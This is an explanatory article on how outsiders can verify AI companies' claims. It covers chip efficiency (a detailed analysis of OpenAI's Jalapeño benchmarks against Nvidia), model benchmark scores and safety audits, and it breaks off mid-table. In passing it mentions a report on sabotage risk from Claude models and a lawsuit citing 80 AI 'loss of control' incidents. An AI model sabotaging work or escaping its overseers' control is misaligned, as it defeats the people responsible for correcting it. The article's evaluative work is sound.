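# Independent testing of AI companies' claims about chips, models and safety

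## What companies claim and what it means to verify it

AI companies publish figures on how fast their chips run, how many test questions their models get right, and how likely their systems are to do harm. In independent testing, outsiders try to find out whether these figures are true. Other industries have long done this. Accountants audit company books, and firms such as Underwriters Laboratories test consumer goods. In AI the practice is new and rather limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed it as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.

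A claim about a chip is usually a ratio, such as the 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt reported in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). A claim about a model is usually a percentage, such as the 85.7% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A claim about safety tends to be a judgement that the risk from a system is low, as in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. Such a judgement has no unit of measurement, and honest experts can disagree about it after reading the same evidence.

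Businesses choose suppliers based on such claims. Investors hear them too. On the day the chip results were released, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, cited them in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* while explaining the company's computing strategy. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude all harm from AI because nobody can tell them how large the risk is. Regulators act when they stop believing a company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The public is in the weakest position because an unsafe model can harm people who bought nothing, whereas a misleading claim about a chip costs the buyer money.

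### How a language model is served

To understand claims about chips, readers need to know roughly how a company serves a model, or runs it for users. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in the memory of one or more chips. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The work has two stages, called prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and stores intermediate results in the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to fetch the weights and the cache from memory again, and it does only a little arithmetic on them.

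Memory speed therefore limits the second stage. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small model of 7 billion weights on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The weights take up 14 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes a second, so reading them all once takes about 7 milliseconds and a single user gets at most about 145 tokens a second. The chip has enough arithmetic capacity for something like 10,000 tokens a second, so with one user most of that capacity goes unused.

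The remedy is batching. The chip serves many users together, and all their requests share one reading of the weights, as *ShuntServe* (2026) explains. In each short step the chip advances every active request by one token, then it does the same again. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) gives the relation for throughput, the total number of tokens per second for all users; interactivity, the speed that one user sees, follows from it:

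- throughput = batch size ÷ time between tokens
- interactivity = 1 ÷ time between tokens

The trouble is that the time between tokens grows with the batch, because every added request brings its own cache to fetch and its own arithmetic. Some invented but plausible figures:

| Users in the batch | Time between tokens | Interactivity (tokens/s per user) | Throughput (tokens/s in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
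| 1 | 7 ms | 143 | 143 |
| 32 | 10 ms | 100 | 3,200 |
| 128 | 25 ms | 40 | 5,120 |

Serving 32 users at once instead of one greatly increases total throughput with little loss of speed for each user. Going from 32 to 128 raises total throughput by 60% but cuts each user's speed by 60%. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that beyond some batch size, throughput levels off while delays grow at an increasing rate. The memory left over after loading the model's weights also limits how many requests fit in a batch.

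*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares serving many users slowly to running a city bus, and serving one or two quickly to driving a race car, which costs far more per passenger. A machine costs the same per hour however its owner runs it, so each token costs more when the machine produces fewer of them. Anthropic's "Fast Mode" for Claude charges roughly 6 to 12 times the price for 2.5 times the speed, according to the blog post *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), which attributes the premium to this trade-off rather than to special hardware.

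A chip's throughput depends on interactivity, the number of tokens each user receives per second, and the gap between two chips can change a great deal as interactivity changes. Patel and colleagues measured two Nvidia products of the same generation, the B200 and the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips in one rack. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130, the advantage had nearly disappeared. An advertisement that promised "three times the throughput" would have been roughly true at 60 tokens a second per user but false at 130.

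### Benchmarks, harnesses and checkpoints

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score on GPQA Diamond, for example, is the share of correct answers. InferenceX, run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is a benchmark for chips and the software on them. It sends a served model a stream of requests of set lengths, for instance about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and records how fast the tokens come back.

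The harness is everything the tester adds around the model: prompts, tools, memory, retries and scoring. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, if a company asks its model each question many times and submits the most common answer, the score will probably rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, says a developer could inflate a GPQA score this way, but it found no evidence that any had.

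A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Companies keep many checkpoints, along with previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A claim such as "GPT-5 scored 85.7%" therefore refers to one version of GPT-5 in one harness on one benchmark, and the number may no longer apply if any of these changes.

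### Four questions inside the word "verified"

When someone calls a result verified, it is worth asking which of four things they checked.

*Did the run happen?* Somebody may have made the figure up, or taken it from a simulation.

*Did the company measure it correctly?* A timer can start late, a scoring script can have a bug, and random noise can shift the result. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and got 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, against OpenAI's 85.7%. The difference is about half a standard error, so the two results agree. But the same noise could hide a small exaggeration. OpenAI could have added about four points to the true score before Epoch's test showed a statistically significant difference.

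A benchmark run can be genuine and accurately timed but still lead to a wrong conclusion if the comparison is unfair. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a case from the first version of InferenceX. Nvidia's entry included a warm-up phase, which let its software compile some code before timing began. AMD, its main competitor, hadn't realised this was allowed and asked about it late in the project. Nvidia, AMD and SemiAnalysis then agreed to ban warm-up temporarily and to make the test up to five times longer, so that start-up time would matter less. Nobody had cheated, and SemiAnalysis took the blame for not having written the rule down.

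*Does the result hold in ordinary use?* Unrelated requests of fixed length are easy to serve. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, produce different traffic. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* lists conversations that grow with each turn, long shared openings, pauses while a tool runs, and parallel branches. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that companies taking part in benchmarks often submit software built for the benchmark, which does not reflect real performance. Safety results have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the test settings.

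### Degrees of verification

The number of these questions that have an answer depends on who ran the test and whose equipment they used. The table is ordered from the least outside involvement to the most.

| Degree | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported result | Very little; the company has only put its name to a figure | Invention, error, a test chosen to flatter |
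| Self-reported result on a public benchmark | A test designed in private to suit the product | Invention, discarded bad runs, tuning for the benchmark |
| Witnessed run | Invention of the runs that the outsider saw | Hidden settings, runs the outsider did not see, an unfair comparison |
| Independent run on equipment the company supplies | Misreporting by the company, choice of the best run | A hand-picked chip or a special version of the model |
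| Independent run on equipment obtained without the company | A sample prepared for the tester | The tester's own mistakes, anything invisible from outside |
| Audit with access to internal evidence | Gaps between the claim and the records examined | Concealment in places the auditor did not look |

A public benchmark helps mainly by deterring companies from inflating their figures, since a company that does so risks embarrassment when others run the same test. This works only if outsiders can get the product. Anyone with enough hardware can test DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. OpenAI, however, plans to put its chip into its own computing infrastructure, so a rival who doubts the figures has no obvious way to obtain one.

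Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that they watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab, but that OpenAI supplied all the numbers and they did not run the full suite. Their visit is good evidence that the chip works and that the runs took place. However, they called the comparison with Nvidia's Blackwell chips "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because a newer Nvidia generation was already starting to ship, and they considered the workload much easier than production use.

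In an independent run, the tester takes over control of the test, but the company keeps some of it. For the February 2026 edition of InferenceX, Nvidia gave SemiAnalysis access to its newest systems and to servers with every type of chip it had made in four years, and its engineers helped to validate and optimise the set-up. A badly configured chip looks slower than it is, so a test without the maker's advice may be unfair to the maker. But with that advice, the tester measures the chip as the maker's engineers would run it, which is not how most customers will. A company that supplies an unreleased model also decides how long the tester can use it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, said in its report that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, one fewer than agreed, and that it had cut the scope of its work.

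Testers who buy or rent for themselves avoid this dependence, but they have less information. They can rent chips from a cloud company or use a model through a paid account. If an outsider's score comes in below the company's, the company may have exaggerated or the outsider may have written a poor test harness, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The order in the table is therefore not a strict ranking. A maker's engineers can get more out of a chip than an outsider can, so a run with their help may be better evidence of what the chip is capable of.

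Safety claims have mostly stayed near the top of the table. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies in November 2026.

### Evaluation and audit

SecureBio's work on Astra was an evaluation, a term Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is narrower and more formal. A qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. An evaluator of Astra might test how well it answers questions about dangerous pathogens. An auditor would also check whether OpenAI released the version that SecureBio had tested, whether it left unwelcome results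 out of its report, and who approved the release.

The distinction matters most for the claim that a company's risk is low. A company can have a well-behaved public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. An accurate evaluation of the public model would then mislead anyone who took it as an assessment of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

"Audited" is not one degree of confidence either. They propose four levels:

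- Limited assurance takes weeks, or at most a few months. The auditor tests several versions of a system and reads a small amount of internal material. This can expose dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policy and paperwork. It cannot expose intentional concealment, since the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value.
- Moderate assurance takes months at least. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads records of decisions, interviews staff and checks that the tested model is the deployed one. Cherry-picked results should come to light. A secret training run probably would not.
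- High assurance means years of continuous access, with authority to examine any system or decision. It should catch most concealment, but not a company that has tampered with the monitoring itself.
- Very high assurance adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections, and is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company will cheat if it can.

By January 2026 only limited assurance had been tried, for example in the review of Anthropic's sabotage report by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Moderate assurance was expected to become practical during 2026, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. OpenAI has since announced embedded evaluators, who work with some of its internal systems, though one critic told Boise State Public Radio that their access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers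 worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Financial auditors have long distinguished error from fraud. The AI audits carried out up to January 2026 could find some of a company's errors but were not designed to detect deliberate deception.

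## Turning a chip claim into a statement that can be tested

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI published the first measurements of Jalapeño, a chip it designed with the chipmaker Broadcom. Based on these measurements, OpenAI claims that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times more "AI work per watt" than rival systems. Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because "AI work" has no unit, the watts might be those of the chip or of the whole data centre, and the advantage changes with the number of users on the chip.

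OpenAI gave most of the missing conditions in an appendix. The table lists them for DeepSeek R1, one of the three models tested. The power figures are for a chip package, meaning the silicon and memory mounted together and sold as one chip.

| What the statement must fix | OpenAI's choice for DeepSeek R1 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek R1, about 670 billion weights | A chip may suit one model better than another |
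| Number format | MXFP4, about four bits per weight | Fewer bits mean less to fetch from memory, but can cost accuracy |
| Input and output length | Nominally 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | Long prompts need arithmetic, long answers need memory speed |
| Operating point | The point of highest throughput | The gap between two chips varies with the speed each user gets |
| Software | No speculative decoding (explained below) | Better software can multiply the speed of the same chip |
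| Comparison system | Nvidia's GB300 | An older rival is easier to beat |
| Unit of comparison | "Mixed" tokens per second per kilowatt | Another unit can reverse the order |
| Power figure | The makers' ratings, 700 W and 1,400 W | Chips often draw less than their rating |

The claim then becomes that Jalapeño reached at most 19,641 mixed tokens a second per kilowatt of rated package power on InferenceX in August 2026, and the GB300 reached 11,781. Both ran DeepSeek R1 in MXFP4 with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out and no speculative decoding. Someone with both machines could prove this claim false.

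The statement should also name the version of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the chip in OpenAI's laboratory ran at 1.70 GHz and that OpenAI planned to raise this to 1.80 GHz. Shan and colleagues add that a revised version, already at the factory, should do about 25% more work per watt, and that software changes had more than doubled throughput at some speeds in under two weeks. A test in 2027 could therefore produce results well above the August figures even if those figures were accurate.

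A chip can also gain speed by calculating less precisely, so the statement needs to cover the accuracy of the answers. Shan and colleagues confirmed that Jalapeño's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were on par with those from Nvidia chips. This result rules out large errors, but problems this easy might not reveal a small loss of accuracy.

One of OpenAI's claims cannot be turned into a testable statement. The company said that Jalapeño's advantage grew in internal tests on OpenAI's own frontier models, but it gave no figures, and outsiders do not have those models' weights.

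### The published figures

OpenAI published peak throughput per kilowatt for its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The last three columns convert these figures to throughput per package.

| Model and Nvidia system | Jalapeño, per kW | Nvidia, per kW | Ratio | Jalapeño, per package | Nvidia, per package | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
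| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.90 | 59,814 | 53,952 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.67 | 13,749 | 16,493 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.53 | 12,737 | 16,607 | 0.77 |

OpenAI did not define "mixed", but it almost certainly means input and output tokens added together. The single-user results support this reading. A GB300 system serving one user on DeepSeek R1 generates 169 tokens a second, and OpenAI gives its mixed throughput at that speed as 118 tokens a second per kilowatt. At four bits per weight, the model takes up at least 335 gigabytes. A GB300 package has 288 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two packages, which are rated at 2.8 kilowatts together. Output would then be at most 60 tokens a second per kilowatt, so the rest of the 118 must be input.

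These figures count eight input tokens for each output token, so about 89% of the "work" they measure is reading prompts. The ratios between the chips still hold because both had the same mix. But 19,641 mixed tokens include only about 2,200 output tokens, so anyone who compares 19,641 with an output-only figure from another source will overrate Jalapeño roughly ninefold.

### Per kilowatt or per chip

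Throughput per package is throughput per kilowatt multiplied by the package's rated power in kilowatts. For DeepSeek R1, that gives 19,641 × 0.7 = 13,749 tokens a second for Jalapeño and 11,781 × 1.4 = 16,493 for the GB300. Per package, Jalapeño trails on two of the three models and leads on the third, GPT-OSS, where it was compared with the GB200, an earlier and less powerful chip rated at 1,200 W.

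TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* said the choice of unit involved a degree of cherry-picking. It put the GB300's lead per package at 20 to 25%, which is slightly off, as the lead works out to 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi.

OpenAI says performance per unit of power is the more useful standard. Shan and colleagues explain why it would think so. Electricity for its data centres limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, and a new grid connection takes far longer to get than a shipment of chips. With one megawatt for chip packages, an operator can run 1,429 Jalapeños, which together process 19.6 million tokens a second, or 714 GB300s, which process 11.8 million. Each Jalapeño is slower, but the total is higher because twice as many can run on the same power. Nvidia is unlikely to object to the unit, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told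 customers that when power is fixed, throughput per watt determines revenue.

The argument fails when something other than power is scarce. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026. As long as chips are scarcer than power, throughput per chip determines how many users OpenAI can serve with them. A company with plenty of both would look at cost per token, which outsiders can only estimate for Jalapeño because OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip and it therefore has no market price.

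Comparing the chips per package also skews the result, because a GB300 package holds two large compute dies (pieces of silicon) and a Jalapeño package holds one. Per die, Jalapeño leads on DeepSeek R1 by a factor of 1.67, the same as per watt. OpenAI's per-watt unit is therefore defensible for estimating how much a power-limited data centre can serve. But it doesn't show that a Jalapeño is a more powerful chip than a GB300, which readers could easily conclude from the press coverage.

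### Rated power and measured power

A chip's rated power is roughly the most its maker expects it to draw for long periods, and the cooling has to handle that much. Actual draw depends on the workload. OpenAI measured Jalapeño's sustained draw at 550 W or less on these tests, below its 700 W rating. It published no measured figure for the Nvidia chips.

The choice between rated and measured power changes the result considerably. With Jalapeño at its measured 550 W and the GB300 at its rated 1,400 W, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 rises from 1.67 to 2.1. If the GB300 also drew 79% of its rating, about 1,100 W, the lead would be 1.67 again, and at 900 W it would be about 1.4. OpenAI used the ratings for both chips, which was right with only one measurement available, even though using Jalapeño's measured power would have been more flattering. But the ratio then depends partly on how cautiously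 each company set its rating.

The chips also account for only part of the electricity used. Shan and colleagues put a full Jalapeño system at roughly 160 kW for 128 chips, including host computers and network switches. That is 1.25 kW per chip, well above the 0.7 kW in OpenAI's calculation. This kind of overhead puts a small chip at a disadvantage, because the operator needs more chips. If each GB300 needed the same extra 550 W, which is only an assumption, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 would fall to 1.3. Shan and colleagues also compared the systems by total power drawn from the grid, and still found Jalapeño ahead of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, in almost all scenarios. So Jalapeño probably still leads when the whole system is counted, but the size of its lead depends on which equipment is included.

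### The "104 times" figure

The most striking claim in OpenAI's appendix is that, on DeepSeek R1 at one particular speed, Jalapeño processed 104.3 times as many mixed tokens a second per kilowatt as the GB300 (12,258 compared with 118).

Both measurements may well be right. The comparison is at 169 tokens a second per user, the GB300's top speed in this test, which it reached by serving a single user. Without a batch, its efficiency at that speed is 1% of its peak. Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens a second for a single user, so at 169 it can still serve a large batch and keeps 62% of its peak efficiency.

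The ratio would be infinite at 170 tokens a second, because the GB300 could not deliver that speed, and it is 1.7 at peak throughput. The figure would matter to a customer who needs exactly this speed and would otherwise dedicate a group of GB300s to each user, but hardly anyone would serve ordinary traffic that way.

News coverage soon omitted the condition. Business Today's *OpenAI reveals how Jalapeño Chip performs, wider deployment coming in 2027* listed "8.6 to 104.3 times more work per watt" and attributed the range to the choice of model. But on DeepSeek R1 alone, the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 104 depending on the operating point.

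A single machine's speed figures can vary widely with the number of requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes results for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, from MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks. With 1,536 requests at once, Vera Rubin produced 48,929 output tokens a second, but each user received about 32 a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second in total and 161 for each user.

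Ratios between Nvidia's own generations have the same weakness. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*, SemiAnalysis found that Vera Rubin had up to 67 times the throughput of a GB300 for the same total cost at 170 tokens a second, which is close to the speed used for OpenAI's figure of 104. SemiAnalysis estimated that Vera Rubin would bring in 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 set-up.

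To check OpenAI's response times, a tester needs to know how many chips ran the model. Jalapeño finished a whole DeepSeek R1 request in 1.65 seconds, compared with 5.99 for the GB300, and those times are the same whether the chips are compared per watt or per package. However, spreading a model over more chips can shorten the response time, and OpenAI's captions don't give chip counts. Shan and colleagues saw the team go from 8 chips per model to 32 within eight days.

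### Speculative decoding

OpenAI ran its main comparisons without speculative decoding on either side. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and accepts those before the first wrong one. The large model can then produce several tokens each time its weights are read, instead of one. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a version called multi-token prediction, in which seven quick runs of the draft model and one pass of the large model yield up to eight tokens.

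Checking guesses takes arithmetic, so the gain is large when the chip has few users and capacity to spare, and much smaller when the batch is full.

OpenAI also published one comparison in which it ran DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño without the technique and on a GB300 with it. Jalapeño's lead fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in peak throughput per kilowatt and from 3.6 to 2.2 in response time. The GB300 would then be about a third ahead per package.

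Turning speculative decoding off on both sides gives a better measure of the hardware, but Nvidia's customers commonly have it on. The 1.5 and 2.2 figures are better for comparing Jalapeño with a GB300 as people use it, though they cover only one model.

They may also understate Jalapeño's performance, since it should gain from the technique too. Shan and colleagues say the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of roughly three to five, and OpenAI expects a similar improvement in latency. For Jalapeño, these were still forecasts in August. The gain depends on how often the draft model guesses correctly, so multiplying the published ratios by three would give only an estimate.

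Even careful readers can get the test conditions wrong. ServeTheHome, reporting live from the talk, wrote that the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction, as if this applied to every comparison, but OpenAI's captions label all three main comparisons as single-token.

### The choice of rival

Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, said OpenAI chose the GB300 because it was the top performer on the public benchmark, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Claims New Jalapeno Chips Outperform Nvidia Processors In Tests*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Vera Rubin was absent, having only just started to ship. That is a fair defence of a comparison made in August 2026, but the comparison is a weaker guide to 2027, when OpenAI expects to produce Jalapeño in volume and Vera Rubin will be the obvious alternative. Jalapeño and Vera Rubin use the same generation of memory, and their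 designs went to the factory within a month of each other. OpenAI's use of the older GB200 for GPT-OSS also needs explaining, since that test produced the 1.9 at the top of its range. TechRadar noted that OpenAI published no GB300 result for that model.

Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with Vera Rubin, using figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July. They found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt and about the same output per dollar, even though only Vera Rubin had speculative decoding. But the July results came from engineering samples with immature software, and Vera Rubin has improved since.

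The September MLPerf results allow a rough check. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that Nvidia claimed Vera Rubin has 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance of the GB300, at 2,300 W compared with 1,400 W. If those figures are per package, Vera Rubin's performance per rated watt is 1.5 to 2.3 times the GB300's. Jalapeño's was 1.5 to 1.7 times the GB300's, so the two chips would be fairly close in performance per watt, although a single Vera Rubin package would do three to five times the work of a Jalapeño. The benchmarks and models differ, however, so this doesn't replace running both chips on the same test.

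Nvidia's other figures don't settle the question. Hardwareluxx says the company earlier claimed three times the GB300's performance per watt. The day before OpenAI's release, Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claimed on Nvidia's behalf up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for AI agents. In November, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gave more than 10 times per watt. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* adds that the November figure was for equal response speed and that MLCommons had not yet confirmed it. All three figures could be true of the same two systems, given different workloads, software and operating points, so none is much use without those details.

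### Nine months or sixteen

Claims about how quickly a company built something need the same care, because they depend on which start and end points the company uses. When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June, it gave the development time as nine months. It described that period as "from design to production" in the summary at the top and as "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out" in the text below. Tape-out is when engineers send the finished design to the factory, long before production in volume.

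| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months (Shan and colleagues) |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out, late 2025 | About a year (ServeTheHome) |
| First code describing the circuits | Tape-out | About 9 months (ServeTheHome) |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Start of volume production, 2027 | At least two and a half years |

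All of these can be correct. In November, OpenAI wrote that its models had begun helping with the design in early 2025, which roughly fits the nine-month count. The wording that includes "production" is wrong on any ordinary reading. Nine months is also the time from tape-out to the August results, so the same number could refer to two different periods.

OpenAI said it believed this was the fastest development cycle ever for a chip of this kind. Testing that would require development times for rival chips, measured between the same start and end points. Otherwise, a rival that counts from its first hire will look slower than a company that counts from its first line of circuit code.

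### A checklist for any chip claim

1. Which model did the company run, and in which number format? Did anyone check that the answers were still correct?
2. How long were the prompts and answers? Were they separate requests or conversations that grew with each turn?
3. Does the token count include input? With 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, that makes it nine times larger.
4. How many users did each system serve, and how fast was it for each of them? Ask for the whole curve. Distrust any ratio taken at the rival's top speed.
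5. Did either side use speculative decoding? How old was the software on each?
6. Which version of the chip did the company test, and how many chips worked together?
7. Why did it choose this rival? Is a newer one shipping, or due before the product arrives? Is the rival the same in every test?
8. What did the company divide by? Work out the result per chip, per watt and, if prices exist, per dollar. If the winner changes, decide which of these is scarce for you.
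9. Is the power figure a rating or a measurement? Does it cover the chip, the rack or the building, and is the basis the same for both systems?
10. Did the company pick its best result from a larger set? Nvidia advertised a 1.8-fold lead for its Vera processor over one from AMD, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* traced the figure to a suite of tests in which Vera's overall lead was 3%.
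11. If the claim is about time, which events start and stop the clock?
12. Who ran the test, and on whose equipment?

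## Watching a run: what an outside analyst can confirm

OpenAI ran the Jalapeño tests itself, on its own equipment, but invited analysts from SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the InferenceX benchmark, to watch at its laboratory. The analysts were there to see whether the chip was real and to benchmark it. Shan and colleagues described the visit on 25 August 2026, the day OpenAI released its results.

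The analysts watched InferenceX runs of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS in person, and saw DeepSeek R1 reach over 700 tokens a second for a single user. They confirmed that all three models did as well on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, as they do on Nvidia chips. OpenAI's engineers also showed them a fluid simulation and the computer game Doom running at 36 frames a second.

Shan and colleagues disclose that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, that they did not run the full InferenceX suite, and that they saw no results from AgentX, SemiAnalysis' newer test with the long, many-turn traffic of AI agents. They also note that the chips were engineering samples, built for testing before production starts.

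It is less clear who ran the benchmark. Shan and colleagues write early in the article that they "ran the benchmark with OpenAI engineers in the lab", but later that they "verified" the runs in person. If the analysts chose the settings and started the runs, the visit came close to an independent run on the company's equipment, but if they only watched, it was a witnessed run. Since every number came from OpenAI, it is safer to assume that they watched. OpenAI wrote only that "we tested it on InferenceX" and did not mention any visitors.

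The analysts probably didn't see all the runs behind the published numbers. Shan and colleagues say they received a series of archive files from the Jalapeño team, and chart how throughput rose from one software version to the next. An analyst who watched one version run can vouch only for that version.

Some news reports claimed more than this. Mint's *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip beats Nvidia Blackwell in AI inference tests* said that SemiAnalysis had "tested the chip". The headline of Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Jalapeno Chip Is Outperforming Nvidia, AMD And Google Chips, SemiAnalysis Says* credited the finding to SemiAnalysis, although the article itself said that OpenAI had done the evaluation. Others were more careful. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems*, referred to "company tests", and Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises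 Faster, Cheaper AI*, said that the results did not come from an independent testing organisation.

### The four questions, applied to the visit

The analysts can confirm that the runs they saw took place. This matters because OpenAI has a simulator of the chip that, according to Shan and colleagues, matches the real hardware to within 5%. A company with such a tool could publish believable figures for a chip that did not work, and nobody could tell from the figures alone. Visitors to the laboratory would be much more likely to notice.

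*Did the company measure it correctly?* It probably did, but the visit adds little evidence. InferenceX's code is public, so the analysts knew what the benchmark should do, but Shan and colleagues do not mention checking OpenAI's copy of the code or timing the answers separately. The evidence on power is weaker still, since only OpenAI measured how much the chip drew.

The analysts titled their article "Better Than Nvidia Blackwell", but in the text they called that comparison incomplete and unfair because Jalapeño will really compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The title is true, but someone who reads only that learns just that a 2027 chip beats Nvidia's outgoing model.

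The analysts' main chart favoured Nvidia in one respect. It showed every rival chip in its best configuration, with speculative decoding on, and Jalapeño without it, yet Jalapeño still led in work per megawatt. The evidence for Blackwell's performance is better than the evidence for Jalapeño's, because the analysts could also draw on SemiAnalysis' own tests of the Blackwell chips, which Nvidia's engineers had helped to tune.

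The visit reveals almost nothing about whether the result holds in ordinary use. Shan and colleagues warn that software that does well on single requests of fixed length may do worse on AgentX, which puts more strain on the parts that route requests and reuse stored caches. They add that Nvidia and AMD have published AgentX results on larger models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and that larger and newer models are harder to get running on a new chip.

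Some of the article's claims go well beyond what anyone could have seen in the laboratory. Shan and colleagues conclude that Jalapeño is "a real high volume ASIC" (a chip designed for one kind of task) and that its software is "already proven". But the analysts saw samples, and they write that production will grow gradually over 2027.

### Speed without accuracy

An analyst who watches a speed test also has to check the answers, because a chip can gain speed by computing less exactly. Patel and colleagues list several ways this can happen: the software may accept a draft model's guesses too readily in speculative decoding, its arithmetic may be unstable, or someone may have configured the server to cut answers short. A server with these faults can have excellent throughput while producing garbage. The speed test would not reveal this, because InferenceX sends the model random data that has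 no right answer. SemiAnalysis therefore runs a separate accuracy check, which has already exposed faults in one way of spreading GPT-OSS over several chips.

For a long time GSM8K was the only test in that check, and it is a blunt one. It has about 1,300 test problems. Suppose a model solves 95% of them. Then:

- standard error of one score = √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,300) ≈ 0.6 percentage points
- standard error of the difference between two chips ≈ 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 points

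A chip that made the model fail one extra problem in every hundred would usually go unnoticed. Patel and colleagues also point out that engineers who compress a model to fewer bits per weight often calibrate it on popular tests such as GSM8K, so the score can stay high while real users get worse answers.

Tests with short answers also miss errors that would show up in longer ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a less exact chip causes a fatal error once in every 100,000 tokens. A 500-token answer then goes wrong 0.5% of the time, which is too rare to distinguish from noise. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens per task makes at least one such error in 39% of its tasks (1 − e^−0.5). Models can often recover from an error, so the real effect would be smaller, but equal scores on GSM8K are still poor evidence that a chip is good enough for agents.

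SemiAnalysis planned to add harder tests, including GPQA and the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A more sensitive method needs no test questions. The analyst runs the same model on both chips, gives it the same long text, and compares the probabilities it assigns to each next token. Any two chips will differ slightly because of rounding, so the analyst also needs a baseline, such as the difference between two generations of Nvidia chips running the same model. A long text provides thousands of comparisons, enough to show a loss of accuracy too small to change a test score.

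### A protocol for a witnessed run

A visit of a day or two could establish much more than the August visit did if the company and the analyst agree on the terms beforehand. In the table, the load generator is the program that sends requests to the chip and times the answers. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

| What the analyst does | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
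|---|---|---|
| Picks the configurations on the day | Tuning for a few settings announced in advance, leaving out weak ones | Tuning for the benchmark as a whole |
| Brings the load generator, on their own machine | A timer that starts late, tokens counted but never delivered | Answers that come from other hardware |
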